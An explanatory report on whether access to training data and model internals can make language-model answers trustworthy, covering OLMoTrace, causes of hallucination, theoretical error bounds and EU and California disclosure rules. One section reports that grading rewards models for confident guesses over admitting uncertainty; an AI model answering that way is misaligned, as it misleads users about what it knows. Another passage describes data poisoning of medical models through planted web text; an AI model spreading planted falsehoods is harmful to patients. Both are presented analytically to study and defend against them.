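# Can access to training data and model internals make language-model answers more trustworthy?

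## What is the proposal, and what would it have to achieve?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Companies and research institutes build these models from enormous collections of text, and people use them to answer questions, draft documents and write software. Many of the answers are right, but the wrong ones are written just as fluently, so an invented date reads like a correct one. Researchers use the word "hallucination" for a plausible, well-phrased statement that is false or unsupported.

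One proposed remedy is to let outsiders examine a model's training corpus and the arithmetic that turns a question into an answer, which a computer can record. The corpus is all the text and other data that the developer used at any stage of training. With this access, outsiders might judge an answer by its origin instead of its tone. People already judge paintings and laboratory samples partly by their provenance, the record of where they came from.

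*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OLMo, a model made by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle. OLMo wrote "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair". The Space Needle is an observation tower in Seattle, and the statement is true, but a reader can't tell that from the wording, because the model could have written 1964 in the same style. A user might ask why anyone should believe it.

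### How a model produces an answer

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. Most current language models use a design called the transformer, which repeats two kinds of layer. An attention layer moves information between tokens, so that the numbers for "built" can reflect the earlier words "Space Needle". A feed-forward layer transforms the numbers for each token separately. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing a text, and they differ for every text. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers the layers use to compute the activations, and they stay fixed once training ends.

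The design of attention layers differs between models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer Ai2 family in which three of every four attention layers reach back at most 4,096 tokens, while the last layer always covers all the preceding text.

After its final layer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. After "The space needle was built for the", a well-trained model gives "1962" a high probability. No step in this loop looks up a document or checks a fact, so the model generates a false year in the same way as a true one.

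Training sets the model's parameters. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, a program compares the model's prediction with the actual next token in the corpus and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Olmo 3's pre-training used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text. Two shorter stages followed, one of 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and one of 50 or 100 billion tokens that included many long documents. Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. Ai2 fine-tuned the model on example answers, trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and then used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, including ones that a program can verify. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the post-training of the Olmo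 3 family at 45 billion tokens, less than one per cent of the total.

The model stores what it retains from training in its parameters. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters, which take up about 64 gigabytes at two bytes each. Its pre-training text takes up about 22 terabytes, more than three hundred times as much, at the four bytes per token that *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* assumes. The model therefore cannot contain a copy of its corpus, although it can reproduce some passages word for word. It also has no record linking "1962" to a document.

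Some assistants search the web first and add the retrieved pages to the text that the model processes. Liu and colleagues give Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews as examples. The answer then depends on pages that the user can open, and the question about the Space Needle becomes two more familiar questions, whether the pages are reliable and whether the answer matches them. The proposal matters most when the answer comes from the parameters alone, because then there is no page to open.

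### The argument in four premises

Anyone who hopes that access will help the user with the Space Needle has to accept four things:

1. Errors in a model's answers have causes in its training data or in its mechanism.
2. People can see these causes if they have access.
3. What they see bears on whether this particular answer is true.
4. The user, or someone acting for the user, can act on it.

A good example supports the first two. One of Ai2's models, with 13 billion parameters, gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2023, although its pre-training data stopped in December 2022. Ai2's *Going beyond open data* describes how staff found the August date in post-training examples using OLMoTrace, a tool that finds word-for-word matches between an answer and the corpus. They then removed statements about cutoff dates from the post-training data of the 32-billion-parameter model. Liu and colleagues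 count 1.6 billion post-training tokens out of 4.6 trillion for that model, so a very small part of a corpus can plausibly produce a specific false statement.

Ai2 wrote only that the model may have learned the date there. To establish the cause, someone would have to delete the examples, repeat the training that used them and check whether the model still gave the date. Almost nobody could do this for a fact the model learned in pre-training. Ettinger and colleagues spent about 47 days on pre-training and its follow-up stages for their 32-billion-parameter model, using up to 1,024 graphics processors, and they put the cost of the whole run at $2.75 million.

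In the cutoff case, Ai2's staff already knew that the answer was false because they had assembled the data themselves. They used the corpus to explain an error they had already recognised. A user who looks at the Space Needle sentence does not yet know whether it is wrong, and wants to use the corpus to find out.

The Space Needle example casts doubt on the third premise. Ai2 found ten documents in the corpus that contain the sentence, but this shows only that it was repeated, and people repeat false sentences too. Ai2 therefore says that users can gain confidence in the statement if they personally verify that the documents come from trusted sources. The user then has to establish the truth by judging the sources, and someone who can judge ten web pages from a corpus could equally judge ten from a search engine. Liu and colleagues go further in their list of limitations, warning against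 reading the retrieved documents as causes of the answer or as supporting evidence for it. Yet the same paper offers fact checking as its first use. These two positions are consistent only if the match serves to direct the user to a source, and the source alone provides the reason to believe the answer.

Access to the mechanism raises the same difficulty. Even if a researcher located the exact parameters that produce "1962", their location would not show whether the date fits the history of Seattle. To help the user, the researcher would need an internal sign that distinguishes true answers from false ones, such as activations that differ depending on whether the model is reproducing something that appeared often in its training data or filling a gap.

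Under the fourth premise, a display of sources or internals succeeds if it helps the user accept more true answers and reject more false ones. If it makes the user equally more comfortable with both, it increases trust without improving judgement. Developers can also use access to find and fix the causes of bad answers, as Ai2 did when it cleaned the data for its next model. This improves answers for everyone without requiring users to inspect anything, but it doesn't help them tell whether a particular answer is bad.

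### Who has made the case

The best-known early argument concerned harm more than factual error. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) described how corpora scraped from the web over-represent dominant views, and how models trained on them reproduce stereotypes and abusive language. It criticized developers for accumulating "documentation debt", meaning undocumented datasets that had grown too large to document afterwards. Such data, the paper said, "perpetuates harm without recourse". It recommended that developers budget for documentation and collect only as much data as that budget could cover. The argument assumes that harms have causes in the data, that documentation makes those causes visible, and that people can use it to mitigate harm or hold someone responsible. It offers no remedy for individual answers and does not depend on the premise about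 the truth of a particular answer. The paper also cautioned that anyone who audits a model for bias must know beforehand which social categories matter, and may miss those they do not think of.

Proposals for documenting datasets go back a few years further. *Datasheets for Datasets* and *The Dataset Nutrition Label*, both from 2018, proposed standard descriptions for datasets, with the second modeled on food labels. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, trace much of the later enthusiasm among policymakers to this comparison. A label helps people choose between products or decide whether a dataset suits some purpose. But a description of a corpus can't show whether one sentence about Seattle is true, just as a food label can't show whether a particular serving has spoiled.

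Ai2 makes the more ambitious claim. At the launch of OLMoTrace, its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, told reporters that the tool turns "a black box to a glass box", GeekWire reported. In Ai2's press release, the tool's lead researcher, Jiacheng Liu, said users "can ensure that the data supporting their outputs is trustworthy and verifiable". The claim relies on all four premises, especially the last two, and goes further than the technical paper, of which Liu is the first author, supports. The press release named healthcare, life science, finance and security as fields where the need is pressing. HKUST Library's post *Look Inside an LLM with OLMoTrace* describes the tool as suited to auditing and regulatory compliance in healthcare and finance. An auditor in those fields could use a record of what went into a model, but the post gives no evidence that the record would help a clinician decide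 whether to accept a particular answer.

The scientific case for access is narrower and better supported. Ettinger and colleagues argue that developers should release the whole "model flow", meaning every stage, dataset and intermediate checkpoint (a copy of the parameters saved during training), so that researchers can study how data shapes behaviour. Researchers do use such releases. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training changes six base models, includes models from the OLMo and Apertus families because their training data are known and their developers published a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. For this kind of research, experts need to be able to see what causes a model's behaviour, but ordinary readers don't.

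### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

How much of this anyone can attempt depends on what the developer has released. A closed model is available only as a service that takes in text and returns text. CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* gives OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of companies that neither offer their models for download nor disclose the data and techniques behind them.

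Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China* explains that they can then run the model on their own hardware and alter it with further training. They can also record every activation while the model writes "1962". The training corpus usually stays private, so a researcher can examine how the model produces an answer and still not know which documents it learned from.

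Fully open models are released with their parameters, training corpus and code. Examples include Ai2's Olmo, the Swiss model Apertus, Stanford's Marin and K2-Horizon, from the Abu Dhabi research institute IFM. *K2-Horizon* (Xing, 2026) describes a family of six models with up to 375 billion parameters. Four of them share a corpus of 22 trillion tokens. IFM's data pipelines also generated roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for pre-training, which makes it harder to judge an answer by its origin. A user who traces a sentence to a newspaper archive has some evidence for it, but one who traces it to synthetic text has only found another program's output, which needs checking in turn.

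Labels such as "fully open" need checking. IFM's *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8*, the description published with the largest model's download, listed "Fully open" among the highlights before the data and training code had been released. Xing's November 2026 paper states that all the materials are available. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) reports that Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, applied a stricter test to 16 notable releases and found that none supplied the complete data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

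### Levels of access to the data

"Access to training data" can mean anything from a paragraph on a website to a hard disk full of documents. Shen and colleagues distinguish two levels, documentation about the data and access to the data itself, and subdivide each. The right-hand column below applies their scheme to the Space Needle example.

| Level | What the developer provides | What a user could learn about the Space Needle sentence |
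|---|---|---|
| 1a: dataset information | Size, kinds of source, use of synthetic, personal or copyrighted material, cleaning and filtering | That the corpus includes, say, web pages and books |
| 1b: supply chain | Who collected the data, when and from whom; licences, consent, vendors, labour | Which suppliers and collections stand behind the corpus as a whole |
| 2a: membership access | A yes or no to the question whether a given document is in the data | Whether one particular article about the tower is in the corpus |
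| 2b: subset access | Samples, portions, or the instructions that generated some of the data | What typical documents look like; the relevant one only by luck |
| 2c: full access | The entire dataset for one or more parts of training, validation and testing | Every passage in that dataset that mentions the tower and the fair |

Only the access in the last row gives the user passages to read and weigh, unless the developer adds a search function to a more limited form. Full access can still be incomplete, because by this definition a developer who releases all the pre-training data but withholds the post-training data provides full access to one component. An outsider with only that access would not have found the false "August 2023".

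Shen and colleagues match each goal of transparency with the least disclosure that could serve it. One goal, close to the question of trust, is to establish whether predictions can be trusted for a user's "specific individual profile". They consider documentation (1a and 1b) sufficient for that, with samples of the data as a way to verify it. Documentation is enough because the question is general, roughly whether people like the user appear in the data. No description of sources will settle a specific question such as whether the tower dates from 1962 or 1964. Good data also doesn't guarantee good output. On the related matter of bias, they point out that a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model, since developers can correct for flawed data during training.

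At each level, outsiders also need to know that the developer trained on the data it disclosed and left nothing out. Omissions are much harder to check for, because a tester has to guess which missing document to look for. It is also hard to define what counts as being in the training data. A search for an exact phrase misses paraphrases and translations, and models can complete a passage word for word even when the corpus does not contain it.

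The scheme covers access to data but not access to the model's internals, which varies separately. Outsiders may have only the model's answers, its parameters and therefore its activations as well, or all of these plus checkpoints from earlier in training.

### Who does the looking

Transparency, explainability and audit are often used interchangeably in this debate. Transparency means that a developer publishes information, whether or not anyone can confirm it. Explainability means that someone can say why a model produced a certain output, by pointing to training text or to parts of the computation. In an audit, someone other than the developer checks a stated claim about a model or its data against evidence that could show the claim is false. A company that announces "we filtered out unreliable websites" is being transparent, but the announcement does not explain why the model gave any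 particular answer. Shen and colleagues judge this level of information extremely hard to verify from the trained model alone, so outsiders who can only query the model have little chance of auditing the claim.

Who examines the training data or internals matters as much. The user with the Space Needle question has one answer, perhaps a minute to spend, and no training in machine learning. An expert auditor may have weeks, thousands of answers to compare, and the skill to search a corpus or record activations. The auditor can establish how often a model gets dates wrong, or whether a certain website was in the corpus, but the user wants to know whether this particular date is right.

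Experience with other disclosures gives little reason to hand users the raw material. Shen and colleagues cite American home loans, where some 50 different forms overwhelm borrowers and do not curb predatory lending, and they expect complete disclosures about training data to overload consumers in the same way. They would rather equip journalists, academics and non-profit organisations to interpret the material for the public. In an interview for IBM's *Trustworthy AI*, a researcher on the OLMo project also conceded that it is hard to connect specific decisions to data points in a way the public can easily follow. Intermediaries would have the skill to interpret the material, but auditors take weeks or months to publish findings about a model in general, while the user has to decide now whether to believe an answer about the Space Needle.

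## How much of a model's unreliability comes from its training data?

The first of the four premises is that wrong answers have causes in the training data or in the mechanism. Some plainly come from the data, but others would occur even if every sentence in the corpus were true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the first author of their paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in autumn. The corpus is unlikely to contain three different wrong birthdays for him, so searching it for the source of the errors would probably find nothing.

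Searching the corpus helps with some kinds of error far more than with others:

| Origin of the wrong answer | Example | What a search of the full corpus would find |
|---|---|---|
| A falsehood repeated from the corpus | A wrong date that many websites copy from each other | The false sentence, though nothing marks it as false |
| A fact too rare for the model to learn | The title of a little-known dissertation | Very few mentions, which is a reason for doubt |
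| A fact that is absent or out of date | A private citizen's birthday; a minister who has since resigned | No mention, or only old ones |
| True pieces wrongly combined | A real film with another film's director | Each piece, but never the combination |
| A guess that training rewarded | A specific date in place of "I don't know" | Almost nothing, because the cause is a scoring rule |

One answer can have several origins. The three birthdays were guesses about a fact that the corpus contained rarely or not at all.

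### Falsehoods in the corpus

Large corpora contain many factual errors. A base model, which has been pre-trained but not post-trained, may repeat them because pre-training rewards it for predicting text whether or not the text is true. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training reduces some of these errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Post-training can also add errors, as it probably did in Ai2's model with the false cutoff date.

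Searching the corpus is the right way to look for a copied falsehood, although, as with the Space Needle, a match shows only that someone wrote the sentence. Old pages can also cause errors, since a sentence about who runs a ministry can be true when someone writes it and false a year later. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, accept that false and outdated text both contribute to hallucination, and report that researchers blame these two faults most often.

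An attacker can also manipulate training data, for instance by planting falsehoods, to make a model misbehave. This is called data poisoning. According to *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, medical models are vulnerable because developers train them largely on web pages and crowdsourced text, which outsiders can write. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2025 *Nature Medicine* article by Alber and colleagues on this vulnerability as part of their evidence that models reproduce errors from their training data.

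Pre-training data is too large for an auditor to read in full, and a random sample is nearly useless for finding a rare planted claim. At a thousand tokens a page, the pre-training text of Olmo 3 would fill about 5.9 billion pages. If one page in a million repeated a planted claim about a drug, about 5,900 pages would contain it, but an auditor who read 10,000 pages at random would have only about a 1% chance of seeing any of them. An auditor with the full corpus could search for the claim directly, but would have to think of it first.

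Benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models, are poor at detecting planted claims for the same reason. If one question in a thousand touches the planted claim, a wrong answer to it lowers the score by a tenth of a percentage point. An auditor would do better to start from a list of claims where an error could injure someone, and check both the corpus and the model's answers against a medical reference work.

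### Why a corpus without errors still produces them

Kalai and Vempala proved that even if every falsehood were removed from its training data, a base model would still produce false statements about what they call arbitrary facts, which no rule predicts. Their example is what a person ate for lunch last Tuesday, and birthdays are another. Arithmetic is different because a model can learn the rule and apply it to sums that never appeared in training.

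The proof rests on an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. The chance that the next statement from a source concerns somebody new is estimated as the share of statements so far whose subject appears exactly once. If a corpus has ten statements of birthdays, with five for Einstein, three for Marie Curie and one each for two private citizens, the estimate for the eleventh is two in ten. Either private citizen would have been new if their statement had come last, so new people seem to appear about a fifth of the time.

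Pre-training pushes a model to produce statements about as often as they occur. A model whose probabilities match real frequencies is called calibrated. For example, when a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of rain, it rains about 30 per cent of the time. A calibrated model trained on this source will therefore write about newcomers roughly a fifth of the time. It has no information about their birthdays, and 364 of the 365 dates it could give are wrong.

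For arbitrary facts, a calibrated base model's rate of false statements is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. The number of these facts matters because it indicates how many other facts the data lacks. The model may well memorise the facts that appear once, so the result doesn't imply that it gets them wrong.

Kalai and Vempala's version covered only text that a model generates without a question. Kalai and colleagues extended it in 2025 to questions and to the answer "I don't know", and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published the extended theorem in *Nature*. With a probability of at least 99 per cent,

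> error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *N* is the number of training examples, *s* is the share of them whose question appears only once with an answer, *E* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and *δ* measures miscalibration.

If a model is trained on 100 million examples about birthdays, and 20 million of them are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else, *s* is 0.20. With 364 wrong dates per person, the second term is 0.0055, and the third is 0.0146. A perfectly calibrated model (*δ* = 0) must therefore answer at least 18 per cent of such questions falsely, even though every training example is true. The same theorem guarantees that some calibrated method errs on no more than about 20.1 per cent, so for a corpus of this size the floor is close to what a model can achieve. With one million examples, the third term grows to 0.118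 and the floor falls below 8 per cent. The 2023 bound gives no floor for birthdays at this level of confidence, because it subtracts 300 times the ratio of true to false statements, which for birthdays is 300/364, or 0.82.

The general proof behind these numbers uses the model to classify statements as true or false. The statements are an equal mixture of true ones and random errors, and one counts as accepted if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues show that the model's error rate when generating statements is at least about twice its error rate when classifying them, less small corrections and *δ*. When no pattern separates true birthdays from false ones, the model classifies them badly, so it must also do badly when generating them.

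An outsider can estimate *δ* by comparing how often the model gives training texts and its own texts a probability above the same threshold. This requires samples of the training data and the model's probabilities, both of which are available for a fully open model. Kalai and colleagues expect *δ* to be small after pre-training, because training would already have uniformly raised or lowered the probabilities above the threshold if that improved the model's predictions.

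### Objections to the bound

The theorem assumes that the training examples are independent draws from an unchanging world, that they contain no errors, and that the correct answers are random and unrelated to one another. Real corpora meet none of these assumptions. Kalai and colleagues argue that errors in the data would only raise the minimum error rate. The assumption that answers are unrelated is less safe, because a model can exploit any pattern in them. Kalai and Vempala concede that models might hallucinate less about "predictable eaters", people who have the same lunch in the same place every day.

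Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that the original framework defines a fact as any statement that the source of the training data could produce, whether or not it is true. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a true sentence that Wikipedia lacks would count as a hallucination. The rates in these theorems therefore don't predict how often a user will read something false.

The most important objection is that a model can decline to answer. Kalai and Vempala say that their result does not make hallucination inevitable, and Kalai and colleagues give a trivial counterexample of a program that has a calculator and a database of fixed questions, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is not calibrated, because it does not produce statements in the proportions in which people write them. Post-training can likewise reduce both hallucination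 and calibration. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

However, giving up calibration isn't enough by itself to prevent hallucination. Das and Srivastava define a model's innovation as the probability it gives to statements outside its training data. Under the same assumptions about the world, they prove that a model that innovates will, with high probability, also hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. The version of Kalai and Vempala's bound with the weakest assumptions includes a correction that grows with the size of the corpus, so enough data might still have removed the problem. Das and Srivastava prove a lower bound without that correction.

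This framework assumes that the training data contains no errors, and it treats a model as safe only while the model repeats that data. A complete match between an answer and the data would prove the answer true, but only because of that assumption.

The bound also fails to explain invented references, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Authors advertise their work, so a book or article usually appears on several web pages. Few references should therefore occur only once, yet models have still invented them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model is at fault because it stores titles less reliably than a database filled from the same data would. An auditor who found the correct reference a dozen times in the corpus would rule out missing data as the cause and need to examine the model's internal workings.

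### Film facts and true pieces in false sentences

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025), which lists Kalai and Vempala as reviewers, tested the relationship experimentally. Very simple models were trained on 10,000 statements about films, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts seen exactly once rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the share of false statements in the models' output rose from about 0 to about 50 per cent. Miscalibration also rose, which allowed the error rate to stay below the share of facts seen once without violating the bound.

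These models choose each item by looking only at the one before it. Every neighbouring pair in their output therefore occurs somewhere in the training data, and a false statement consists entirely of true pairs. Miao and Kearns give the example of a sentence that correctly puts Timothée Chalamet in *Dune: Part Two* but names Christopher Nolan as the director instead of Denis Villeneuve. Large models don't work from pairs, but the example shows why checking a sentence with a phrase-matching tool is difficult. The tool could find the actor with the film, and the director's name on thousands of pages, even though the sentence as a whole is wrong. The full combination never occurs, which is a sign of the error, but a true statement in new wording would also have no match.

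Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned transformer models on short biographies and repeated a small part of the training examples, in some cases only 5 per cent. This reduced hallucination by up to 40 per cent without lowering accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight set-ups. Developers usually do the opposite and remove duplicates from their data. An auditor who checks only whether the sentences in a corpus are true will miss this effect, because two corpora can contain the same true sentences and still produce different error rates if one repeats some of them.

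### Facts that are rare or new to the model

Models also fail on facts that the corpus seldom mentions. Kandpal and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, used software that recognises names to count the pre-training documents relevant to each test question. A document counted if it contained both the entity in the question and the entity in the answer, such as the Space Needle and its architect. Models answered correctly more often when there were more such documents. This held across several question sets and corpora, and for models as large as 176 billion parameters. Kandpal and colleagues describe the relationship as causal as well as correlational. They estimated that the models of the time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little support in the data, and found that letting a model retrieve documents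 reduced its dependence on what it had seen in training.

Later tests confirmed the pattern. In *Head-to-Tail* (2023), the accuracy of GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2 fell steadily from popular entities to obscure ones. But even in the popular group, GPT-4 answered only 48 per cent of general questions correctly, and for the best-known entities in academic life it answered only 16 per cent correctly. Frequency was therefore a better guide to which questions were harder than to whether the model would answer them correctly. Both models are long out of date, but the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, February 2026) concludes that failures on rare, specialised, cultural and time-dependent knowledge persist even though larger models have improved average performance.

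Someone with the whole corpus could repeat Kandpal's count for a single answer. If the count for a dissertation title were two, that would be a good reason to check the title elsewhere, but it would not show that the title is wrong.

Post-training can cause errors even when the training examples are true. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied fine-tuning on facts that the model did not learn in pre-training. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises their finding that the tendency to hallucinate grows with the proportion of new facts. Kalai and colleagues add that fine-tuning on new information can lower the rate of hallucination at first, then raise it. Follow-up research suggests two explanations. When a fine-tuned model meets a question it can't answer, it may imitate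 the answers it was trained to give on unfamiliar examples. It may also over-generalise what it has just learned, since newly learned names become more probable even in unrelated contexts. Most of this research tested models on short factual questions answered from memory, so it is weaker evidence about long answers.

An auditor could confirm that every one of those fine-tuning examples is true and still miss the cause. To find out whether a fact was new to the model, the auditor would have to test a checkpoint from before post-training, which some fully open releases include.

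### Guesses that training rewards

A model that doesn't know the answer can say so. Kalai and colleagues blame much of the guessing on the way developers grade models. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the model has any chance of being right. With a 10 per cent chance, for example, it expects 0.1 points from guessing and none from abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one gave only partial credit. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language account of the research, acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Their influence is indirect, because developers use the scores to choose data, training methods and finished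 models. Evidence of this influence would be in the code that scores answers during reinforcement learning and in the developer's reasons for releasing one version over another. A fully open release normally includes only the code.

In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models of late 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, many of them obscure. They then added a check in which each model answered twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. The table gives percentages of all questions. The share of wrong answers is the difference between two published scores, plain accuracy and a score that deducts a point for each error.

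| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 |

Newer models have since replaced all four, and Kalai and colleagues warn that they used default settings and did not design the test to rank models. More recent figures are less certain. The website Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, answered 57 per cent of the questions correctly on a knowledge benchmark run by the firm Artificial Analysis. According to the site, when the model did not know the answer, it gave a confident wrong one nearly nine times in ten. If that rate excludes the questions it answered correctly, it gave wrong answers to somewhat under 39 per cent of all the questions.

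The consistency check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude Opus 4.5, which already abstained most often. It did this without changing the training data or the parameters. The training data may still explain why the models lacked the knowledge, but something in their behaviour distinguished many of the bad answers from the good ones, and by default they answered anyway. The check also lowered each model's accuracy by 3 to 13 percentage points, so a developer who ranks models by accuracy alone would reject it.

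## What do developers disclose about the training data of deployed models?

To trace a wrong answer to the training data, one first has to know what the data was. For most closed models, the fullest public account is now a form of a few pages that European law requires developers to fill in. California has a similar law but no form, and the one statement made under it that is quoted below is even shorter.

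### The European summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and many other products, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the summary must cover every stage from pre-training to post-training, and developers of open models must publish one too. It need not cover web pages that an assistant retrieves while answering.

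The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and may leave out information they cannot recover if they state and justify the gaps. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these developers, has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that the office can also request technical documentation, run evaluations and demand corrections.

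How much a developer has to reveal depends on where the data came from. A developer must name any public dataset that makes up more than 3 per cent of its public data of that type, such as text or images. For websites the developer scraped itself, the Commission asks for the top 10 per cent of domain names by amount of content, though small companies can list fewer. For licensed data, a developer only has to say whether it used any and what type of media it was. Developers have to name other private datasets only if the public already knows about them, and they don't have to publish the proportions in which they mixed their data.

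Developers report the total amount of text as one of three ranges, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a ten-thousandfold span. The policy organisation Open Future had proposed precise figures, and its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the Commission for settling for broad ranges. The Commission gives trade secrecy as its reason and cites a passage in the Act that calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive" instead of "technically detailed".

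In the first year, few of the largest developers complied. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released new models with no more than a paragraph on their training data, although all three had signed a code of practice that commits them to publish the summary. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reviewed five summaries in March 2026. It passed four, including the one for Apertus, and failed Microsoft's summary for Phi. It found none from OpenAI, Google or xAI. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, three days before enforcement began.

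In late August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. More than 30 companies that had published no training-data summary received a request, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, which gives the date as 29 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin, reported 39 summaries in early August. By early December AIAL's running scoreboard, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80, along with 46 models that appeared to need a summary and had none. New releases explain part of the increase, but the prospect of fines seems to have prompted many of the summaries.

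### California's twelve categories

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its text, California's *Civil Code section 3111*, applies to generative AI systems released since the start of 2022, including free ones. It exempts systems whose only purpose is security or the operation of aircraft, and national security systems available only to federal bodies. Other developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets that covers twelve points:

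- the sources or owners, any purchase or licence, the collection period, and any use of synthetic data
- any content under copyright, trademark or patent, any personal information, and any aggregate consumer information
- the number and type of data points, any cleaning and its purpose, how the data serves the system's purpose, and the date of first use

The law prescribes no format. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in a single statement of about 260 words. OpenAI acknowledges that its data may include copyrighted works and personal information, but names no dataset, supplier or website. Of the law's twelve points, data cleaning probably affects the reliability of answers most directly, but OpenAI writes only that it uses "a variety of techniques" to improve performance and accuracy.

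Shen and colleagues note that AB 2013 puts no agency in charge of enforcement. The state's attorney general would probably have to use a general unfair competition law, which carries a maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) reports that a federal court rejected xAI's challenge to AB 2013 in March and that the company is appealing.

### GPT-6 Astra, line by line

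OpenAI put its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on the European market on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated the day before, follows the Commission's template.

| Line of the form | OpenAI's entry | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens | How much more, and the share from each source |
| Other media | More than 1 billion images; more than 1 million hours each of audio and video | The same |
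| Latest data | Some collected as late as 6 August 2026 | How much of the data is recent |
| Public datasets | Common Crawl by name, others by type | Which editions of Common Crawl, and which pages OpenAI kept |
| Licensed data | Neither "yes" nor "no", but "Other", with a note about partnerships | The partners and what they supplied |
| Other private datasets | Yes, from a "diverse set of domains and contexts" | The suppliers and subjects |
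| Crawled websites | Academic, patent, legal, government, document-sharing, community and regional sites | The name of any site |
| User data | Interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings | How much, and on what subjects |
| Synthetic data | Output of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and of unnamed internal and third-party models | Its share of the corpus, and whether anyone checked it for errors |
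| Other sources | Material from vendors and from experienced professionals | The professions and the tasks |
| Illegal content | Measures that "may include" filters, keyword rules and classifiers | Which of these OpenAI applied |

The entry for Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, names a dataset that anyone can download. But the archive comes in dated editions, and AIAL points out that without the edition nobody can tell which pages a developer started from. The Commission's template also asks developers for a link and, if they used only part of a dataset, their general approach to choosing that part. OpenAI provides no link. It mentions filtering for quality and safety, removing duplicates, reducing personal information, applying websites' opt-out signals, and using a US government list of piracy sites to exclude some domains. It does not say how much any of these steps removed.

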